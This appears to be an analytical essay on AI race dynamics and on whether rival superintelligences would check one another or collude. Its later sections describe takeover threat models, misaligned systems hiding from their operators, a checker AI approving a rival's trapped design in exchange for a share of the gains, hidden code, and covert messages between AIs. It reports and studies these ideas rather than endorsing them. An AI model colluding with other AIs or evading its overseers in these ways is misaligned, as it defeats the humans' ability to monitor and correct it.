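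In most recent economic models, more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a certain number, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. In an interview with her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

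Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar argument. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that with three competing laboratories this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then implies a risk of 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four or five. If all three laboratories followed a common rule that served their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

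In the main version of Gan's model, the total danger at any given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. The risk rises from 53 to 81 percent because each laboratory bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize, so it races harder. The increase doesn't come from adding up independent chances of failure. When Gan instead gives every laboratory a fixed danger of its own, the total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in the cases calculated, although each may race less hard.

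There is less evidence about how people actually behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but they found no significant difference. The players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

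Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had, and those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a laboratory that loses control of a superintelligence endangers its rivals too.

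### What laboratories did in 2026

OpenAI's charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The clearest recent example of competition affecting a safety decision comes from Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

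The company said the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) also announced measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, so the new policy was not simply a retreat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

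People disagree about how firm the original promise was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but was not wrong. A company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise for other reasons would also have reason to blame its rivals. Still, Gan's model implies that a competitor would struggle to keep a promise to stop alone. The episode is good evidence that competition changes what laboratories are willing to promise, but we can't tell from it how much more dangerous any particular model became.

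Laboratories can also agree to take precautions together. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan doubts that it will slow the race. In the model, requiring every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 percent. The laboratories offset part of this reduction by putting more of their remaining computing power into faster research.

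### Could a careful leader lower the risk?

Some people accept all this and conclude that the most careful builder should try to get ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending extra time on alignment. A builder can pause for six months without falling behind only if it has a large enough lead, such as a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to offer its rivals a deal on safety once it was clearly going to win.

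Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader would have to care enough about safety to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The lead must also last. If rivals can steal the leader's model or learn from its outputs, a year's advantage may shrink to a few weeks, and the leader will have shown everyone else how to go faster. A country that speeds up to gain a lead also has less time for safety in the meantime.

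A careful builder might also lead its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and that a cautious government project could have a similar effect. Gan is less optimistic. In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up or slow down depending on the size of the prize, and under the main assumptions they don't change their pace. If it slows down a great deal, they slow down too, but by less.

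Suppose that five builders each have an independent 10 percent chance of failure, and one of them reduces its own chance to 2 percent. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the total risk falls only from 41 to 36 percent. If the careful builder finished first and could stop the other four from finishing, the risk would be 2 percent. Most of the benefit of a careful leader would therefore come from its ability to use its superintelligence to stop the others.

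## Would rival superintelligences hold one another in check?

A careful builder could use its superintelligence to stop its rivals, but then that company or government, or its machine, would rule the world. Many people would prefer counterbalance, the restraint that rival superintelligences might exert on one another. If a Chinese system escaped human control and started taking over power stations, an American system might notice and stop it, and vice versa. Nobody would need to build a flawless system or win a race. Several writers think something like this could work, for quite different reasons.

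### Fear of retaliation

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons." The venture capitalist Albert Wenger replies in *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, on his blog Continuations, that this comparison is a reason to want more than one superintelligence. He says the bomb's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union early on, after which neither side could start a nuclear war without destroying itself.

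Wenger's title comes from the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilizations in space keep quiet because a more advanced one might find and destroy them. A superintelligence trying to take over the world would need a lot of computers, energy and factories, and its rivals would probably notice it acquiring them. They would have a reason to attack it even if none of them cared about people, since a system that controlled everything would control their resources too. Wenger expects a prudent superintelligence to keep only what it needs for its own projects and otherwise stay out of sight.

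This would benefit people mainly because the machines would stay small. A superintelligence trying to avoid notice would not cover the world's farmland with solar panels. However, a system that can hide from other superintelligences can also hide from its operators, who then could not correct it or switch it off. Humans could not hide, and attacking them would be risky only if the other systems objected. A system that finds a rival might also strike first, before the rival finds it, as happens in the novels. Wenger admits that many superintelligences might join forces against humanity, and calls the possibility of a stable balance only "somewhat reassuring".

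### Constitutions and institutions

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, relies on institutions more than on fear to keep rivals in check. It takes the United States Constitution as a precedent. Its framers did not expect officials to be angels, so they gave each official limited powers and set the branches of government against one another. They accepted slower government in order to prevent tyranny.

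An economy of AI systems could work in a similar way. Suppose one system designs drugs and has to buy chemicals from another, while a third checks the orders and a fourth controls the money. None of them has enough access to do much damage alone, and each achieves more by trading with the others than by fighting them. Even a system with strange goals would then have a reason to defend the rules. The Foresight Institute concludes that as long as AI systems can get what they want only through voluntary exchange, their goals need not worry us. It adds that this depends on each participant being small. If one grows to nearly the size of the rest of the world combined, it no longer needs anyone's consent.

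The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro thought that humans would probably be too slow to monitor advanced AI systems, but that the systems could monitor each other under a constitution that all of them wanted to preserve. He said this in a 2007 talk, which a participant transcribed in the online discussion of Bostrom's book opened by *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014). According to *Superintelligence 13*, another guide from the same reading group, Hanson takes a similar view of human society. He thinks people trust their neighbors because the same institutions keep the peace among them all, not because they are confident that their neighbors share their values.

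Bostrom calls this social integration and discusses it as one way to give an AI system an incentive to behave. He imagines a billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation that eventually becomes more powerful than she is. Even if its directors lose interest in her cause, the foundation will obey the law and pay its staff properly, because otherwise it might face fines or closure. A superintelligence among equals might obey the law for the same reason.

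Bostrom's main objection is that legal and economic penalties cannot restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage. So unless takeoff is slow, several projects might have to deliberately synchronize their progress to keep any of them from pulling ahead. He adds that an AI system might obey every law and still be useless to the people who built it. He compares this to a foundation whose mission comes from a random word generator, which would be "not a species-level threat, but surely a wasted opportunity." He also does not expect superintelligences to learn kindness from those around them, as children often do, because a system with other goals would have reasons to resist any change to those goals.

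It is also unclear who would enforce the rule that every exchange must be voluntary. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, asks why such a rule would apply to dealings between the strong and the weak. Cats get people to feed them, pet them and take them to the vet, but people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats have no say in it. In a harder case, a large enough population of AI systems could give off so much heat from their computers that people struggled to live on Earth. McCluskey asks whether that would count as an involuntary interaction with humans, and whether the AI systems would care if it did. The Constitution protected citizens partly because they could vote, serve on juries and refuse to pay taxes. An AI constitution would protect humans only if they, or systems acting for them, had some comparable power.

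### Many partly aligned systems

A coalition of imperfect systems might supply that power. McCluskey considers a world with many AI systems, each of which wants roughly what humans want but with random mistakes. One might care too little about privacy, for example, and another might be much too cautious about accidents. If the systems bargained as equals and their mistakes were independent, the mistakes would tend to cancel out and the compromise would be close to what people want.

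We can estimate how much this would help by treating the compromise as an average. If each system's values are off by a typical amount of 1, the average of n independent systems is off by about 1/√n, which is 0.45 for five systems and 0.1 for a hundred. But suppose the mistakes have a correlation of one half because the developers trained their systems in similar ways. The average of five is then off by 0.77, and the error is still about 0.71 with a million systems. McCluskey thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly uncorrelated mistakes. The calculation is also optimistic because it weights every system equally, whereas a real bargain would give the most weight to the most powerful systems, which need not be the ones with the best values.

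### Defenses built in advance

Other protections do not depend on any superintelligence's goals. The Foresight Institute recommends computer security that would hold however intelligent the attacker was, along with an "active shield" of sensors and machines that watch one another for physical attacks. seL4, a small piece of software that can serve as the core of an operating system, shows that part of this is feasible. Its developers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires, so even a superintelligent attacker would find no programming errors to exploit.

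People could start building such defenses now, with the help of AI systems that are still too weak to be dangerous. The defenses would be useful against a single superintelligence as well as a group. But a proof that software is secure does not cover the employees who have passwords to it, and in Bostrom's words, human beings "are not secure systems". A superintelligence that could not break into a power company's computers might persuade, bribe or threaten someone who worked there.

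### The Polarity Problem

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, makes the most careful argument for counterbalance and tentatively concludes that multipolar outcomes are safer for humanity than unipolar ones. In their example, each new power-seeking AI system has only a ten percent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about ten percent of them will be aligned, and humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do in international politics.

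This argument depends on there being many systems. If there are five, and each has a ten percent chance of being aligned, there is a 59 percent chance that none is. The argument also depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. The next table gives the chance that people are safe, assuming that the systems are equally powerful and independently aligned.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Five systems, one protector is enough | Five systems, most must be aligned |
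|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99.1% |

If one aligned system is enough to protect people, having several systems helps however likely each is to be aligned. If protection takes a majority, having several helps only when each is more likely than not to be aligned, and otherwise it makes things worse. In either case, several systems that all share the same flaws are no safer than one. Counterbalance is therefore most promising for someone who is already fairly optimistic about alignment and wants protection against the occasional failure. In the philosophers' example, where each system has a ten percent chance of being aligned, having several helps only if one friendly system could hold off several unfriendly ones.

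Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognize that long wars between superintelligences could kill people who had no part in them, even if many of the systems were aligned. They think multipolar outcomes are safer on balance, but accept that the opposite could be true if persistent conflict is likely enough.

Most of the paper is about whether several systems would survive at all. The basic model has a leader, which tries to disable its rival, and a follower, which tries to protect itself. Three lengths of time decide the outcome: A, the time needed to prepare an attack; D, the time needed to prepare a defense; and L, the lag between the leader and the follower. The leader wins if

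A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defense takes 3 and the follower is 60 days behind. The leader attacks on day 6, before the follower's defenses are ready on day 63. But if an attack takes 30 days and the follower is 15 days behind, the same 3-day defense is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. The leader always wins if an attack takes less time to prepare than a defense, however small its lead. It also wins if its lead is longer than the time it needs to prepare an attack, however quickly the follower can prepare a defense.

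The follower could attack instead, but it starts L days late, so it succeeds only if A + L < D. That is impossible in both examples above. The follower could succeed only against a leader that needed weeks or months to defend itself and had not already attacked.

In later versions of the model, the systems decide whether an attack is worthwhile. As with a takeover attempt against humans, that depends on the chance of success and on how bad failure would be. If failure has no consequences for the attacker, the leader has reason to attack even with a tiny chance of success. If its rivals would respond by ending trade or striking back, it needs better odds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making the consequences of a failed attack worse for the attacker.

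Uncertainty also favors peace in the model. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead must consider that an opponent may already be preparing an attack, so it is more likely to spend its time on defense. Having more rivals also favors peace, because an attacker that wants to rule alone must beat all of them. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five is 33 percent. However, that chance would remain 80 percent if the rivals all ran similar software and the same attack worked on all of them or none.

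These results suggest that keeping AI systems uncertain about each other's progress might prevent a war between them, but the secrecy this requires could make it harder for governments to notice a dangerous system. Similarly, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that having more builders makes a multipolar outcome more likely but also makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems, or to find and disable them in time. They therefore do not claim that extra builders make people safer overall.

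The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents may fight when they have reasons to lie about their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A follower that gave up half its computers to avoid an attack would be even easier to attack the next month. If superintelligences could make reliable deals, more of them would probably survive, but they could also make them at humanity's expense.

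### How large a lead would end the balance?

Rivals can check one another only if they are about equally powerful. Bostrom asks how quickly a lead would turn into a decisive strategic advantage, and he starts from the rate at which an AI system improves. This rate depends on the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power, and on how hard it is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance:

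rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

In one of his illustrations, engineers supply nearly all the effort up to the crossover, and the system doubles in capability every 18 months. Once the system does most of the work itself, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover it is a thousand times as capable.

Now suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path six months later. Bostrom's formula gives these results, where 1 is the capability of either system at its own crossover:

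| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 17.9 | 259 | 3.8 | 69 |

While people do most of the work, the leader stays about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. A year after the crossover, it is still only a little more than twice as capable. It then gains an overwhelming lead within a few months, even though the follower stays the same number of months behind. The ratio would have stayed at 1.3 if capability had kept doubling every 18 months, and it would have been 64 from the start if capability had always doubled every month.

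The table's last rows are the least reliable. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and says improvement would slow as the system approached physical limits. If Thorstad is right that ideas become harder to find and that experiments take time, the slowdown might come much earlier, and a six-month lead might never produce a large advantage. Still, the table suggests that a long period of near equality is poor evidence that the balance will continue.

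In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, by contrast, the length and shape of takeoff make no difference, because the leader and the follower both go through it and only the lag between them remains. However, this assumes that both systems need the same time to prepare an attack or a defense. If the leader is 69 times as capable when it attacks, it will probably prepare much faster than its rival can respond. The speed of growth then affects the outcome, because it shortens A for the leader while D remains long for the follower.

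A leader may not need fast growth to dominate its rivals. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical conquests that a leader could dominate the world even if AI improved continuously and many projects took part. Kokotajlo estimates that a lead of 3 years might be enough if AI made technology advance 10 times as fast as before, or 0.3 years if it advanced 100 times as fast. Either lead would be worth about 30 years of ordinary progress. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten or more times as fast, since rivals would then catch up as quickly as they used to, relative to the pace of progress.

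A project could be far more capable than any one rival and still be weaker than all of them together. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start stealing everyone else's. He made an exception for changes that were both rapid and unexpected.

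The billion-dollar budget of Christiano's project now seems very small. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year. A company with a quarter of that budget would need only about a sixtyfold increase in productivity to reach the scale that Christiano's project would have reached with a 10,000-fold increase. Governments could still confiscate the company's data centers, but they would have to act before its systems could resist.

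A superintelligence might also form its own coalition. The same discussion compares a takeover to the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro, who each defeated an empire with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies. The allies wrongly expected to come out ahead. Kokotajlo suggests there that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI system advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. It is therefore risky to assume that everyone else will unite against the strongest system. Some governments, companies or weaker AI systems may prefer to help it, particularly if they think it will win anyway.

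An economic lead might last without any war. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing dominance. A leading country might, for example, use the profits from its AI systems to buy most of the world's new chips, which would give it better systems and higher profits. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes ways the United States or China might gain influence as AGI arrives, but also ways either might lose it. A country could have the better AI system and still lack the factories, electricity or public support to make much use of it.

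### Copying and the gap in late 2026

Several forces help followers keep up with a leader. Bostrom compares them to the shelter a cyclist gets from the rider in front. Followers can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, steal its secrets or learn from its success that something is possible. Secrets used to last much longer. China kept silk-making secret for over two thousand years, whereas the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

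Espionage could make the gap very short. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI laboratories have told him that Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated their companies and could take whatever it wanted. The laboratories could protect themselves better, but doing so would slow them down in the race with their competitors. Rivals could also narrow the gap without a break-in through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

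Bostrom thinks that a technology leader could get so far ahead that its followers can no longer copy it. They may not understand the methods they steal, or may not have the equipment to use them. A superintelligence could make copying even harder, because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire and might be good enough at security to stop leaks completely.

In December 2026, the best public Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones. The real gap could be larger, because outsiders cannot easily compare models that laboratories have not released. Resources are also uneven. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. He writes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if computing power were all that mattered. The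 gap in models is much smaller than the gap in spending, which suggests that other factors matter too, or that copying makes up for some of the difference.

A rival some months behind the leader can still balance it while capability doubles every year or two. In the table above, the same lag is far too long once the leader's system does most of the work of improving itself. A stolen copy would also be of little use to a thief with a tenth of the leader's computers to run it on. Even if theft and distillation kept rivals equal, they would also make the rivals' systems alike. If China steals an American superintelligence that is secretly misaligned, both countries will have a powerful system, but neither will be able to trust its own to stop the other's.

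### If attack is easier than defense

Even equally capable systems can protect one another, or us, only if defense is not much harder than attack. In the Polarity model, the leader wins whenever an attack takes less time to prepare than a defense, even if its lead is a single day. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this condition is fairly likely to hold for cyberattacks, at least when neither side invests much. A defender has to find every weakness, since an attacker needs only one that was missed.

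The balance between attack and defense may shift as both sides invest more. If a system has 100 weaknesses, and the attacker and defender search independently and find the same number, the attacker can use the ones it found that the defender missed.

| Weaknesses found by each side | Weaknesses the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
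| 100 | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker until each side has found half of the software's weaknesses. After that it helps the defender, but the defender is not safe until it has found nearly all of them. Superintelligences might be able to do that, so cyberwarfare between mature superintelligences could favor defense after years of favoring attack. The dangerous period would come when AI systems are very good at finding weaknesses but people have not yet repaired most of the world's software. This is a good reason to use AI systems to find and fix weaknesses before the systems become capable enough for a takeover.

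Software may be the easiest thing to defend, since a company can send the same repair to a billion computers overnight. Protecting people from an engineered disease would take longer. The disease might spread around the world in weeks, while a defender would have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people in every country, so even a defender as intelligent as the attacker could lose. Good air filters, protective masks and early detection would help, but they would have to be in place beforehand.

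A disease would also do no direct harm to a rival superintelligence. Its data centers might eventually fail without people to maintain them, unless robots had taken over that work. Two systems could therefore be well defended against each other while humans remained easy to kill.

### Would any of them protect humans?

A balance of power between strong parties often does little for weaker ones. The European powers restrained one another in Africa, and in 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory there. The agreement helped them avoid war with one another, but they still conquered most of the continent. McCluskey makes the same point about chimpanzees, which gain very little from a better balance of power among humans.

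Humans might get some protection by accident. A system might stop a rival from seizing a country's power stations because it didn't want the rival to have so much electricity. But it would have no reason to leave the power stations with their owners afterward. If two systems both wanted the land that people live on, each might stop the other from taking all of it, and they could then divide it between them.

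The Foresight Institute hopes that superintelligences would keep us as trading partners because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave some tasks to humans because it had more valuable things to do. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on, or that trading with them would be worth more to the superintelligence than the land and energy they use. In his discussion of multipolar outcomes, Bostrom gives the example of horses, whose numbers in the United States collapsed after cars became popular.

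Humanity can count on protection only if at least one powerful system values human beings or reliably obeys people who do. That system must also be strong enough to defend them and willing to take risks to do so. An American system that obeyed its government would protect Americans, but the government might not let it start a war with a rival superintelligence over people in another country. An aligned system might also be reluctant if it calculated that the war would kill more people than it saved.

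Protecting people may also put a system at a disadvantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest there may be an "alignment tax": an aligned system might be slightly less capable because it has to respect constraints that others ignore. It would have to guard cities, farms and hospitals as well as its own computers, and it could not use weapons that might kill the people it was protecting. A misaligned system that was otherwise its equal would have an advantage at the start, because it would have only itself to protect. The aligned system might still win if most of the other systems were also aligned, or if it had a large share of the world's computers.

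### Why a balance might not last

Even if several superintelligences coexist for decades while people remain safe, Bostrom gives reasons to expect that a singleton might still form later. One is a second technological transition, in which a new invention, perhaps a much better design for AI systems or a much faster way to manufacture machines, could give one party the decisive advantage that nobody obtained the first time. The balance must survive every such invention, so the risk of failure adds up over time. With an independent 5 percent chance of failure in each decade, for example, the chance of at least one failure would be 40 percent over a century and 92 percent over five centuries.

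AI systems might also favor very large groups. Human organizations become harder to run as they grow, partly because employees have their own interests and may compete for promotion, hide bad news or sometimes sell secrets. Bostrom notes that the parts of an AI system need not have any such interests. A million copies of one system that cared only about the same goal could work together without much supervision, and any of them would accept deletion if that served the goal. Such a group could grow well beyond the size at which a human company or government would become unmanageable. If it used its resources better than smaller groups did, it would tend to grow faster than them, and one of several fairly equal powers could end up larger than all the others combined.

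A singleton could also form peacefully, by treaty. Bostrom thinks that the powers in a multipolar world would gain a lot from one. They could avoid wars and arms races, take time to check new AI designs, postpone other dangerous inventions and share out the resources of space without a scramble. They could also guarantee everyone a basic standard of living. The main obstacle, as with most treaties, is making sure that the parties comply. They might solve this by setting up a joint authority strong enough to punish any of them, which would itself be a singleton under Bostrom's definition.

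If governments still controlled their systems when they signed the treaty, humans would have created a world government of some kind, which might be good or bad. If the governments had already lost control, the machines would be the parties to the treaty. It could then prevent war between the machines very effectively but contain no provision for humans.

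## Would the superintelligences cooperate with one another and leave humans out?

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to reach a settlement that leaves humans out, and he does not think they would need a long rivalry first. In points 34 and 35 of AGI Ruin, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he imagines a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. The natural result, he writes, is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity." They would cooperate because fighting is wasteful, and they would exclude humans because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot tell which promises it will keep.

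Point 35 is about using one AI system to check another. Suppose a company asks one system to design molecular machinery and a second to look for traps in the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The company hopes the checker will expose any trick, since the checker has no use for staples. But the designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved the design, and a checker that could verify this commitment would do better to approve the design. The designer could also hide code in the design that the checker would understand but the company would not. That code would create a new superintelligence to divide the universe between the two systems. Collusion is this kind of cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the humans who set them to compete or to check one another.

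The argument that superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave humans out applies to misaligned systems. A superintelligence that obeyed its government would conspire with a foreign superintelligence only if its government told it to.

### Promises written in code

Conspirators often have trouble trusting each other, and game theorists represent this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A and B are misaligned systems with a single chance to conspire against their overseers. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep quiet or inform. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with A's given first:

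| | B keeps quiet | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A informs** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps quiet, A gets 3 by informing and 2 by keeping quiet. If B informs, A gets 0 by informing and −1 by keeping quiet. Informing is better either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore inform, as their overseers want, and each gets 0, although each would have preferred the 2 they would have got if both had kept quiet.

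The result can change if the players are computer programs that read each other's code before choosing. Game theorists have studied such programs since the 1980s. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of them a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest example is a program that keeps quiet if its opponent is an exact copy and informs otherwise. Two copies get 2 each. A player who switches to another program gets at most 0, because the other player's program then informs.

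*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a trivial edit to one program, such as adding a comment, is enough to make the other defect. An American and a Chinese superintelligence would not be exact copies unless one country had stolen the other's.

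Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, therefore studied a program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles the question. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

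If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates and does the same.

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. If its logic is sound, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. A real machine cannot search for proofs forever, but Duclaux and colleagues confirmed with computer-checked proofs that a FairBot with a high enough limit on proof length also cooperates with a copy of itself.

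Another of the programs, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates, since it loses nothing by defecting. Humans who could not understand a superintelligence's code could not make their cooperation depend on what the code would do. In that respect they would resemble the program that PrudentBot exploits. Unlike that program, they could still respond after seeing what the superintelligence did, but only if they had kept enough power.

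These programs are only a few lines long, but nobody can prove much about how a large language model will behave. A program can instead simulate its opponent. Two programs that did this could simulate each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) uses a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent did in the simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, two of these programs always end up cooperating, after about 20 levels of simulation on average. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects would earn only 0.15 on average against one of them. A superintelligence could use this method on a rival it did not understand, but it would need a copy of the rival to run.

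### How much would rivals know about each other?

States would try to keep their superintelligences' weights secret, so the systems might have only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues tested how partial knowledge affected eight simple programs. Each program received some information about its opponent and cooperated only if it was confident enough that the opponent met its criteria for cooperation.

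Programs that required 80 percent confidence all defected until the information removed 48 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, at which point every simulated population became fully cooperative. Programs that required 50 percent confidence needed much less of the uncertainty removed, 14 percent if the information came from the opponent's behavior and 7 percent if it came from the opponent's code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when the information identified their opponent exactly.

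In these simulations, successful programs became more common over time, which is not how a handful of superintelligences would develop. Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium at every level of information, so two systems that distrusted each other at first might continue to.

More encouragingly, Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, both defect as they would in the ordinary game. For example, a program's good record in tests is weak evidence of how it will act in the real encounter if it can tell the two apart. A Chinese superintelligence that obtained some American code would still have to confirm that this was the code running in the American data centers.

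The verification would not have to be perfect. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice with probability r, because B can partly predict what A's program will do. With the payoffs above, A expects 3r − 1 from keeping quiet and 3 − 3r from informing, so it should keep quiet if r is greater than two-thirds. This assumes that B's choice responds to A's program. If the two choices merely tend to be alike, many decision theorists would still advise A to inform.

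In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis outlines how superintelligences could predict each other without seeing any code. Good reasoners should converge on the same methods, so each system could predict what the others would decide by considering what it would decide itself. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well might give the police the same alibi without discussing it first. But systems that reason the same way can still reach different conclusions if they know different things, and a system working for China's government would have seen different secrets from one working for America's.

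The superintelligences might get the missing information through espionage. Each government would probably tell its superintelligence to break into the other's data centers. A system that succeeded could read its rival's weights, run a copy of the rival, and leave a message that only another superintelligence would notice. The officials who ordered the operation would learn only what their system chose to report.

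### A successor that divides the gains

Even if the systems trusted each other enough to act against humans, the stronger one might turn on the weaker one afterward. Yudkowsky's second route, a jointly built successor, would prevent this. Ruthenis describes how it could work. Each system writes down its own goals precisely. They then design a new system that pursues a weighted sum of all their goals, check the design, and hand everything they own over to the new system, so none of them has the means to cheat. Humans could not take part, because they don't know how to write down their own goals this precisely or check that a machine pursues them.

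A literal weighted sum would be a bad deal for one of the parties. If the successor values each paperclip at 0.6 and each staple at 0.4, and both take the same resources to make, it will make only paperclips. The system that wanted staples would insist on a rule that divided the resources instead, and it would have to verify that the successor would follow the rule. This would make the bargain harder to reach, but still possible.

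A more serious obstacle is that each system would have to solve its own alignment problem. Its developers failed to give it the goals they intended, and it might not know exactly what goals it had. Until it could specify them, it would have the same reason as humans to fear a successor more powerful than itself. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to solve this problem, and also thinks they could prevent one another from sabotaging the successor during construction, perhaps using cryptography. Both are possible, but being more intelligent than humans doesn't guarantee that they could do either.

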